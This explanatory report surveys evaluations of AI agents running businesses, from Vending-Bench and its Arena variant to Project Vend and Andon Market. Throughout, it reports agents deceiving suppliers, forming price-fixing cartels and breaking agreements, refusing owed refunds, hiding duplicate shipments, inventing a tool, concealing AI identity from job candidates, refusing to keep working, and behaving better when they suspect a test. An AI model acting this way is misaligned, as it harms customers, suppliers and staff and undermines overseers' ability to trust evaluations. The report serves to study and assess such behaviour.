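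Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, because hard questions take longer and that could explain the whole pattern. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were much less consistent. Bigger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or slightly less consistent on the hardest ones.

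The paper drew heavy criticism, largely for concluding that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM pointed out that the paper measures incoherence as a share of the error, which doesn't show how large the error is. A model that is almost never wrong can therefore count as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thought that the paper overstated the evidence about larger models. In a reply, the paper's side accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing went too far. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, argued that simple, measurable definitions are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

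*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* objects to the main result, suggesting that a long chain of reasoning may support more of the possible answers to a question than a short one can. The scatter would then be a property of the questions and reveal little about the models. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that it mixes faults that have different causes and need different fixes.

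According to the reply to RobertM, the paper measured consistency across separate attempts, not within a single run. It therefore does not show that an agent running a shop contradicts itself more on day 30 than on day 1. It does suggest that one successful rehearsal of a long job is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. An assessor can find out which kind of error an agent makes by replaying the same saved moment 30 times. If the answers vary, the agent can draft an order several times and combine the drafts, but it must do this before the order goes to the supplier. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers but the bias stayed the same, so averaging would not help the agent that always orders 30 cartons.

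### Warning signs during a run

Studies of coding agents suggest that many failures develop gradually, so watching an agent could give some warning of them. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 914 failures in which an agent had found the right part of a program but submitted a faulty repair. In 40% of them, the agent had abandoned or damaged its own progress. In the most common pattern, seen in 266 cases, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of the changes survived into the final version.

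In five cases the agent wrote the exact reference repair and later destroyed it. Kim and colleagues recovered all five by submitting the earlier version, which passed the tests. Saving good intermediate work is therefore useful, but they recognised these versions by comparing them with the known answer, which a shop does not have. One type of collapse did not depend on the length of the run, so a larger context window may not prevent it. A comparable sign in a shop would be an agent that keeps changing the same price or rewriting the same order without settling on anything.

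Sometimes an agent writes down a problem and carries on without investigating it. In one task, the agent had to work out which variables influenced which, given that nothing influenced a variable called U. Its analysis produced two arrows pointing at U. The agent noted the contradiction and reversed the arrows without checking what had gone wrong. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for such moments in 44 runs by a small Qwen model. Of the 16 runs it flagged, 15 failed (94%), compared with 13 of the other 28 (46%).

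The result is promising, but the evidence is limited. With a second model, Gemma4-31B, the failure rates were 75% and 55%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Counting words such as "but" and "however" predicted failure almost as well. The first flag also came late, typically when 84% of the run was over, which left about nine steps. That may be enough time to stop a payment, but it doesn't help anyone decide on day 1 whether to trust an agent for a month. The method also requires access to the agent's written reasoning.

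Asking the agent about the state of its business may give an earlier warning. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) reports tests in three artificial environments where researchers gave an agent more things to track and made those things depend more on one another. Success dropped sharply past a certain point, and the agent's accuracy about the state of its world gave an early signal of the drop. A shop that adds products, staff and suppliers month by month could cross such a point without any change in the agent. The owner can check by regularly asking the agent what is in stock, what is on order and who is owed money, and comparing the answers with the records.

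In more severe breakdowns, an agent may start looping, contradicting itself or inventing tool results. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) calls this a meltdown and proposes to detect it from the entropy of the agent's recent tool calls, which a program can calculate without reading the agent's reasoning. But nobody knows yet how often this method would raise false alarms in a shop that is running normally, where a holiday rush also changes which tools the agent uses.

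### Whether better models remove these faults

There is good evidence that better models and scaffolds will remove some of these problems. The large models of 2025 could already handle 100 turns of simple work without the length of the text making them less accurate, and reasoning stopped the Qwen3 models from copying their errors. Open pressure to abandon a goal, which worked on GPT-4o-mini, had almost no effect on its successors. Pinning prevented the loss of rules in Chen's main tests, and two of the seven models, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, rarely or never broke a rule after compaction even without pinning.

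Models from 2026 still had other faults. Without pinning, five of Chen's seven models broke rules in 19% to 59% of sessions. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 36 research and engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours. Each model attempted each task three times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst models were 0.24 apart in their average scores but only 0.12 apart when each model's best attempt counted. The weaker models could often find a good solution but did so less reliably. For a business that will run an agent once, the average matters more than the best of three.

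Li and colleagues also found that an agent's record of earlier attempts usually improved its next solution, but sometimes led it to carry forward a wrong conclusion or stick with a mediocre approach. When they gave models experience from other tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.09 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.02. Being misled by earlier experience is a different problem from copying wrong sums, and stronger reasoning may not solve it if the agent cannot check its notes.

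GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code varied less between runs in their own makers' scaffolds than in a shared one, although their best results hardly changed. But compaction, which developers added to help agents run for longer, is also part of the scaffold. Chen and colleagues write in their survey that it is still an open question how much of the remaining weakness lies in the model and how much in the scaffold.

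Several results have not been retested on newer models. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for inherited drift, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini for inconsistent errors, and GPT-5 for overwritten repairs. Newer models may no longer have these faults, but a higher score on short tasks would not establish that. An owner changing models can test for inherited drift directly by giving the new model a copy of the old agent's history, including its worst week, and checking what it does next before it gets access to the bank account.

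## Testing agents in a simulated business

In a simulated business, an assessor can watch an agent trade through months of simulated time in a few hours, repeat the experiment, and let the agent fail without hurting anyone. Andon Labs has published results from one such simulation, Vending-Bench, since February 2025, and Claudius ran on nearly the same code. The results are useful as evidence about AI models and as a guide to designing long tests, partly because some scores are easy to misread.

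### The first Vending-Bench

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave an agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent searched the web for wholesalers, ordered goods by email, set prices and collected the takings. For physical jobs such as stocking the machine, it wrote instructions to a second AI agent that stood in for a human worker. Each action took between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, which consisted of its cash, the money still in the machine, and its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

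The suppliers and customers were software too. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, using information from the web about real companies, and a formula determined what customers bought. Each product had a reference price, a normal level of daily sales, and a price elasticity, which sets how strongly sales respond to the price. For example, with an elasticity of −2, a price 10% above the reference price would cut sales by 20%. Sales also depended on the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer, with random noise added. An agent that kept good records could therefore learn what sold and when. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that weekends were busier.

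Each model played five times. One person also played for five hours, knowing no more about the task at the start than the models did.

| Player | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 65 |
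| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, went wrong when the agent tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived. It wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the business, appealed to an executive team that did not exist, and then announced that it was closing down. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, the agent took this for theft and wrote a report to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". The scaffold kept sending its standard reminder to continue, but the agent, which still had $476, kept refusing, saying that the business was dead and the matter was now for law enforcement.

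Other models responded differently to the same kind of misunderstanding. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and did no more business for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods came, and then threatened the supplier daily, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up early, but hundreds of messages later it inferred from the date on an old email that the goods had arrived, and made some sales.

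Most of these derailments started with the delivery date. The supplier's confirmation gave only a day, the agent checked its stock that morning, and the goods arrived later that day. A person would probably have looked again in the afternoon. A confirmation that gave the hour might have prevented many of the derailments, so their frequency in this test depends a good deal on one detail of the simulation. A small mistake about the state of the business was enough to end it, and the agents rarely recovered. Both findings probably apply more widely.

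Backlund and Petersson also tested whether a full memory could explain the failures. The scaffold showed the agent only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, although the agent could also keep notes. For nine models, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the 30,000 tokens filled up. The correlation was 0.167, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up, and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history.

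This is good evidence that the growing length of the text was not the main cause, because the text stops growing once the memory is full. It is weaker evidence against forgetting as the main cause. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory had filled, when the scaffold begins to discard old text, and nine averages are too few to rule forgetting out. The test also never came close to filling the models' own context windows, which held between 100,000 and 2 million tokens.

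### Averages and worst runs

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average net worth was more than twice o3-mini's, but Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of five runs, while o3-mini did so in four. An owner with 1,000 vending machines might prefer Sonnet because its best runs would pay for the failures, while someone with one machine and no savings might prefer o3-mini.

The worst runs also matter to people outside the business, and the average balance doesn't measure their effects on those people. Haiku's threats and Sonnet's report to the FBI both came from failed runs. In a real business, a supplier and the FBI would have had to deal with them.

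The choice of average also affects how agents compare. Suppose one agent ends four runs with $12,000 and a fifth with $100, while another ends all five with $9,620. Both have an ordinary average of $9,620. The geometric mean, which multiplies the five balances together and takes the fifth root, is $9,620 for the steady agent but only about $4,600 for the erratic one. Andon Labs' current leaderboard offers both averages, but neither replaces publishing the result of every run.

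Five runs are also too few to reliably detect rare derailments. Even if none of the five derails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that a run derails is about 45%. A leaderboard based on five runs can therefore show that one model usually earns much more than another, but not that either is safe to leave alone for a year.

### Vending-Bench 2

In November 2025, Andon Labs released a harder version. The agent again starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but it now has a full simulated year, however many steps it takes per day. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. *Vending-Bench 2* describes a messier business, which draws on the lab's experience with real vending machines. Some suppliers now quote unreasonable prices or switch the terms of an offer, and even honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go bankrupt, and customers can demand refunds. The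 agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock counts for nothing.

The best score roughly tripled in a year. The table combines Andon Labs' leaderboard with a figure for Gemini 3 Pro from Futurism and one for Gemini 4 Carbon from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese technology news item.

| Period | Model | Average final balance |
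|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| By May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Gemini 4 Carbon earned about a quarter of that. Because the $63,000 is an estimate, it is a less solid comparison than the actual result of the one person who played the first version.

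The averages are also imprecise. Andon Labs gives a margin of $2,094 either side for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7, so the $245 difference between them is almost no evidence of which model runs the business better. The gap of more than $4,000 between Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra is much stronger evidence.

Newer models do not always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. The repeated rewriting resembles the behaviour of the coding agents that kept editing the right file without making progress.

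Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs turned its reasoning effort down from "Max" to "High". At "Max" it produced about five times as much reasoning text, and the scaffold compacted the model's history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the extra compactions made the model forget more. Nobody has tested this by changing only the number of compactions, but the explanation fits the experiments on lost rules. The difference between the two settings also shows that a model's score depends on its reasoning effort as well as its scaffold.

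### Prices, promises and rivals

A single agent in a simulated market can cheat its suppliers and customers, but fixing prices takes at least two sellers. Economists had studied whether AI models would fix prices before Andon Labs set models to compete with each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market with few sellers. The agents saw past prices and results but could not send each other messages. They soon charged more than competing sellers would, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes to the wording of their instructions affected how far prices rose. Searching the agents' messages for agreements would have found nothing, so a test for collusion also needs an estimate of what prices would be under competition.

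Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Vending-Bench 2, lets agents make such agreements openly. Each agent runs its own vending machine at the same location and is scored on its own balance. The agents can email each other, trade and send each other money. TechFeed reports that in a round on 24 July 2026, the agents knew their rivals were AIs but not which model ran which machine, because they had human pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

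All three were paying $1.50 for a bottled drink. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. In Arena, customers almost always choose the cheapest option. If 30 customers a day wanted a drink and all three machines charged $2.15, each would sell ten bottles and make a profit of $6.50. By charging $2.14, Sol could sell all 30 and make $19.20, until the others responded.

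The threat of retaliation can hold a cartel together. In another game, Opus 4.8 agreed to coordinate prices and charged about 34% more for its main drinks. It threatened a price war against rivals that undercut the agreed prices, and expected to win because it had more cash.

According to Andon Labs, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its two rivals in the July test, while one rival broke two and the other broke one. The count shows how far other agents could rely on Opus 5 to keep its agreements, but it is a poor measure of harm, because customers benefit when a seller breaks a promise to keep prices high. An assessor should record what each agreement was about, and count joining a cartel separately from breaking a cartel agreement.

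Several reports mixed up the two tests. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* linked Opus 5's balance of $11,182 to a year of competitive play in which it broke agreements with rivals. That balance is the average of five runs of the solo test, where Opus 5 had no rivals. Its Arena balance was about $7,000. Breaking agreements therefore cannot explain the record score, and it did not win Opus 5 the July round either.

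### Lying to suppliers

Agents also deceived suppliers in the solo test. According to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it had been buying from competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40%.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule probably misses some lies, but it prevents assessors from mistaking forgetfulness for dishonesty.

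Claude Opus 5.5 met the rule in both ways. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. In another, it asked a supplier to lower the price of a soda from $1.35 to $1.00, and the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

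The same post reports that Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, and wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, also kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. GPT-6 Astra never lied in the lab's tests, yet it earned more than any of these three. Agents can therefore do well in this simulation without lying, even if a particular lie increases profit.

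Behaviour also changed between model versions. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times over four games and never took part. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a split this complete would occur only about once in 200 times. However, they faced different rivals, which may explain part of the difference. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds, so its refusal to fix prices did not reflect general honesty.

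### When an audit and a simulation disagree

On 25 July 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Within days, TechFeed and others reported Andon Labs' finding that the same model had invented bids and broken agreements.

Both results can be correct. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with other recent models, and a model can be the least deceptive of a group and still deceive. The tests also cover different situations. Anthropic's automated audit examines many separate transcripts, while Vending-Bench has an agent run one business for a year, and the agent has a reason to mislead the supplier in almost every negotiation.

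Test length alone could produce a large difference. A model with a constant 0.1% chance of lying at each step, for example, would lie at least once in about 2% of 20-step conversations but in more than 99% of simulated years of 5,000 steps. An audit that reports the share of deceptive conversations would therefore give a very different result for this model than a simulation that reports whether the agent ever lied. A rate per step, or per opportunity to lie, would allow a fairer comparison.

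Opus 5 may also have recognised the audit as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure from Anthropic's report on the later Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity looked for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The investigator found such cases in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the models' behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the audit's results for the effect of awareness.

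The simulation is more relevant than the audit to someone deciding whether to let Opus 5 negotiate with suppliers, because it includes that job. The audit covers a wider range of behaviour and may be a better guide to other jobs. To investigate why the two tests disagree, an assessor could replay saved moments from just before the model lied, first unchanged and then without the demand for profit or the long history.

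### Profit as the only goal

An obvious objection is that Andon Labs' instructions invite this behaviour. They tell the agent to maximise its profits and its bank balance, and say it will be "judged solely" on the balance at the end of the year. A model given no instructions about honesty might reasonably treat the task as a game in which bluffing is allowed. The agents can also message one another, and in Arena they have a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, but no rule plainly forbids fixing prices. Opus 4.8 reasoned that coordinating prices was a business strategy because it was not against the rules of the simulation.

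The objection weakens any claim that these models would lie for an owner who told them not to, but it does not explain why models with the same instructions behave so differently. In the five Arena games that Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes, GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and Claude Fable 5 was the only one of the three to initiate collusion. Real owners also ask for profit and rarely list everything an agent must not do, and Claudius had similar instructions.

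A second set of runs would be useful, with one sentence added to the instructions to forbid false statements to suppliers and agreements on price. If the lies stop, the owner has a simple remedy, provided that the scaffold keeps the sentence through every compaction. If they continue, the profit instruction cannot be the whole explanation. It would also help to test several wordings, because Fish and colleagues found that instructions that seem harmless can change prices.

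### Agents that know it is a simulation

Some models recognise that the business isn't real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". It also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales.

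An agent that recognises the test may treat its suppliers worse because it thinks they are imaginary, or better because it thinks somebody is marking its work. It may also run the business differently. Fable 5.2 suspected that bankruptcies and complaints were traps. It was partly right, because Andon Labs designs some suppliers to cheat. The model placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, and paid 40% more than other models for the same goods. It finished twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs thinks the model's caution explains only part of this result, but the score may still understate what it would earn in a business it believed was real.

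peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect of awareness directly, though not in a shop. In an environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Still, a gap as large as Fable 5.2's suggests that good behaviour in an obvious test may be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

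Andon Labs responds to the suggestion that Fable 5 misbehaved because nothing was real by pointing out that the model still had limits. It lied and colluded, but refused to commit insurance fraud even when the lab tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the limits depend on how easily somebody could detect an action, rather than on how much harm it would do. The refusal shows that knowing about the simulation did not remove every restraint, but not that Fable 5 would fix prices in a real market. Its training may have dealt more thoroughly with insurance fraud than with price-fixing.

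Opus 4.8's reasons for behaving well are also a concern. When it refused to join a cartel, it usually seemed to do so to avoid a punishment programmed into the simulation, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect why it acts, but an agent that is honest only because it expects to be checked may behave differently when nobody is checking.

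Assessors can apply peralice's method to a simulated business by running it unchanged, then with a line saying it is a test, and then with a line saying it is real. If the agent behaves the same way each time, recognising the simulation probably has little effect on its behaviour. The third version requires lying to the model, and the lie may not work. Removing the giveaways may work better, for example by using a business that no published paper describes and emails from a real business. A trial in a real shop avoids some of these problems, although an agent can mistake a real shop for a simulation too.

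### Few runs, and other simulations

Andon Labs warns against reading too much into one evaluation. Because it had only five Arena games, it turned to other business simulations that it uses internally and ran 24 more games. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 games and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to form a cartel, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. This is some evidence that Fable 5 colludes more, but it is much weaker than the evidence from the complete split between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

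Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, so it had more opportunities to collude. Andon Labs adjusted for the total number of emails, and Fable 5's rate of coordination emails was still more than double. This adjustment is worth making whenever one agent is more active than another. An assessor also cannot count three agents in a competitive game as three independent observations, because each responds to the others. Running more games with different combinations of rivals would add more information than studying the same few games more closely.

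Other simulations can show whether a result depends on the details of running a vending machine. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several from the same year. Merchant-Bench and StoreBench each give the agent one online store, E-Commerce Bench has up to four stores that share a warehouse, and RetailBench simulates a supermarket. Merchant-Bench is a useful second test because an online store has no machine for a helper to restock, so the agent cannot fail in exactly the way that ended many early Vending-Bench runs. If a model invents supplier quotes in both Merchant-Bench and Vending-Bench, that behaviour is less likely to be specific to one simulation.

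An agent's final balance does not show how it earned or lost money. *AutoVend* describes other benchmarks that score separate parts of the job or trace gains and losses to particular actions. An assessor could apply the same approach to conduct by recording, alongside the balance, every false statement that meets Andon Labs' rule, every refund the agent owed but did not pay, and every message it sent to somebody outside the business.

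Minor settings can also change the results. When Backlund and Petersson removed the $2 daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before, because with no fee to pay it often just waited for the next day. An assessor should therefore match the real business's rent, starting cash and delivery times as closely as possible, and use the same scaffold and instructions the agent will have when deployed.

A company that plans to sell the same agent to thousands of shops could afford more runs. According to Andon Labs, a simulated year costs $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. The 59 clean runs needed to bring the 95% upper limit down to 5% would cost about $6,000 with Sol and $48,000 with Astra, though that is a lot for the owner of one vending machine.

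## Running a trial with real money, staff and customers

A simulation contains only the people and problems its designers put into it. Agents in real shops have had to deal with a customer who proposed an illegal contract for onions and an employee who kept arriving late, neither of whom appears in Vending-Bench. Anthropic cites the variety of such unplanned situations as one reason for running Project Vend. A field trial also tests whether the agent has the physical facts of the business right, such as whether the kitchen has a stove.

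A trial in a real business can't be rerun from the same starting point, and its mistakes affect real people. Field trials are therefore most useful for finding kinds of failure nobody had thought of. An assessor can then build those failures into a simulation and count how often they happen.

### Setting the rules of the trial

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the lab's early trials, which used seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The machines had more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. As in Project Vend, the agents made the business decisions and people from the lab helped with the physical work.

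The assessor first has to set a budget, which should limit what the agent can promise as well as what it can pay. One of the lab's agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a happy hour in which everything cost $1. It agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price and let a customer buy $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It estimated that it had taken $40 for goods that would cost about $493,000. A cap on payments would have stopped it from buying the truck but not from promising to sell one. After a customer questioned the plan, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

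The next decision is which actions the agent may take alone. Payments and emails to strangers are harder to correct than a wrong price on a bag of crisps. Andon Labs kept a person at the final step of every purchase. This helped when somebody copied a lab employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Human review also stopped an email that an agent had written to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing its algorithms, on behalf of a customer who pretended to have $1 million.

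The trial also needs good logs. The lab's staff could read nearly all the conversations with customers, but not all the reasoning, tool calls and messages between agents. Other AI models therefore checked short, overlapping stretches of text in real time. These models could detect obviously harmful content but often couldn't determine whether a statement was true, so the lab also gave the saved history to a reasoning model in much larger pieces.

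Even a complete transcript may not expose a false statement. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart. The tool did not exist, but when a founder challenged the agent, it gave a name for the tool and a list of its inputs. An assessor should save the full text for later replays and also compare the agent's statements with records the agent did not write, such as bank statements, stock counts and the scaffold's list of tools.

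### What counts as an intervention

Andon Labs reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" from its team. Reminding an agent of its profit goal often steadied it, so the sales figures reflect the work of both the agents and the staff. The staff also issued refunds by hand, and when they were slow, one agent filled its reasoning with talk of a nuclear "payment apocalypse" and wrote many useless notes.

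A workable definition of an intervention is anything the people running the trial do that changes the agent's next action or the result of that action. Customer complaints and ordinary work by shop staff don't count, because any shop would have them. Physical help and routine approvals are still worth recording, since both take time that a real owner would have to pay for.

| What the trial's staff do | Example | What to record |
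|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Restocking the fridge | Hours and cost |
| Approve an action unchanged | Completing a purchase | Time spent |
| Block or change an action | Stopping the email to MIT | The action the agent proposed |
| Remind or advise the agent | Telling it to search its memory | Exact wording, and the agent's decision before and after |
| Take over | Reversing a decision or replacing the agent | The reason, and how long it lasted |

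With these records, the assessor can report the actual results and estimate what would have happened if every proposal had gone through. In the MacBook case, no money was lost, but the proposed sales would have lost nearly the full price of each laptop. The estimate is rough because one bad sale would also have changed later events, but it still shows how much the result depended on the reviewers.

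### Project Vend's second phase

In December 2025, Anthropic published the results of a second phase of Project Vend. Claudius, which had lost money in the first phase, ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. It could collect payment before ordering, but still had to ask a person to make purchases.

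Anthropic also required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Another change was less successful. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away fell by half. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part.

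Cash, the chief executive agent, reduced discounts but did not solve the problem, and Anthropic concluded that the business may have become profitable in spite of it. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so its approval was a poor check on Claudius's judgment. A merchandise agent named Clothius was more useful, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate job.

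Cash and Claudius also chatted through the night. Nearly 13 hours into one conversation, they were congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs had seen similar behaviour in its own trials, where grandiose language seemed to build up over time and was often strongest between agents. In extreme cases, the agents stopped using their tools efficiently. More forceful instructions eventually stopped the overnight conversations at Anthropic. Neither a short test of Claudius alone nor logs of its conversations with customers would have revealed the problem.

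The required checks did not help with problems nobody had anticipated. An engineer proposed agreeing in advance on a January price for onions. Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides settling any difference from the market price. If onions had risen to $0.80, the shop would have owed the engineer $60. Neither agent noticed that a 1958 law bans such contracts in the United States, and Cash withdrew only when another employee pointed this out.

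Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. In both cases, the agent backed down once a person explained the problem. But its procedure covered only prices and delivery times and didn't include a legal check.

### The Wall Street Journal newsroom

By then Anthropic's employees were starting to tire of tricking Claudius, so the company let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the set-ups from both phases. The agent had to order stock, set prices and make a profit, and the journalists quickly manipulated it, according to *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (Vending Times, 2026). Saporiti's *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence* reports that they got free snacks and a PlayStation 5. Slashdot reports that they talked the agent into giving away its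 entire stock and that the business went bankrupt.

The newsroom test shows that good results with one group of customers may not carry over to another. The reporters were trying to break the agent, so their results don't show how it would do in an ordinary newsroom. A shop open to the public would probably face fewer such attempts, but even a few could be expensive. If a shop makes $1 on each snack, giving away one $500 games console cancels the profit from 500 snacks. A cap on the value of anything the agent may give away would limit this loss, even if the agent remained easy to persuade.

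### Andon Market

Andon Labs then gave AI agents a harder business to run. In *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, lukaspetersson wrote, "Running vending machines is too easy for them now." The store, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 and was run by Luna, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Accounts of Luna's independence differ. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports Petersson saying that Luna had no direction on what the shop should be, though the founders signed the lease and helped with permits. NBC News reports that the team gave Luna initial priorities, such as hiring someone to run the shop day to day, and still approves significant purchases.

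*On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written as its agent Luna, says that Luna ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed staff schedules without anyone's approval. This can all be true if Luna makes the small decisions and people approve the large ones, but only a log can establish that it is, since agents sometimes report things they have not done.

Luna advertised jobs, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. It did not tell some candidates that it was an AI when it thought telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. When one candidate remarked that the interviewer's camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. A test that only asked Luna whether it was an AI might therefore have found nothing wrong. The assessor also has to check what the agent discloses without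 being asked.

SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports that Luna paid its two female employees less. The store lead was a man, so a difference in duties might explain some of the gap, and there were too few employees to show how Luna sets pay in general. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the bathroom, then mistook them for stock and put them on sale. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* says Luna often reordered products that did not sell.

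### The dismissal

*The AI Manager Wrote the Rule* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the attendance policy Luna forgot called for a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days. Goryachev also writes that the employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts received no warnings, which contradicts the account in The Next Web.

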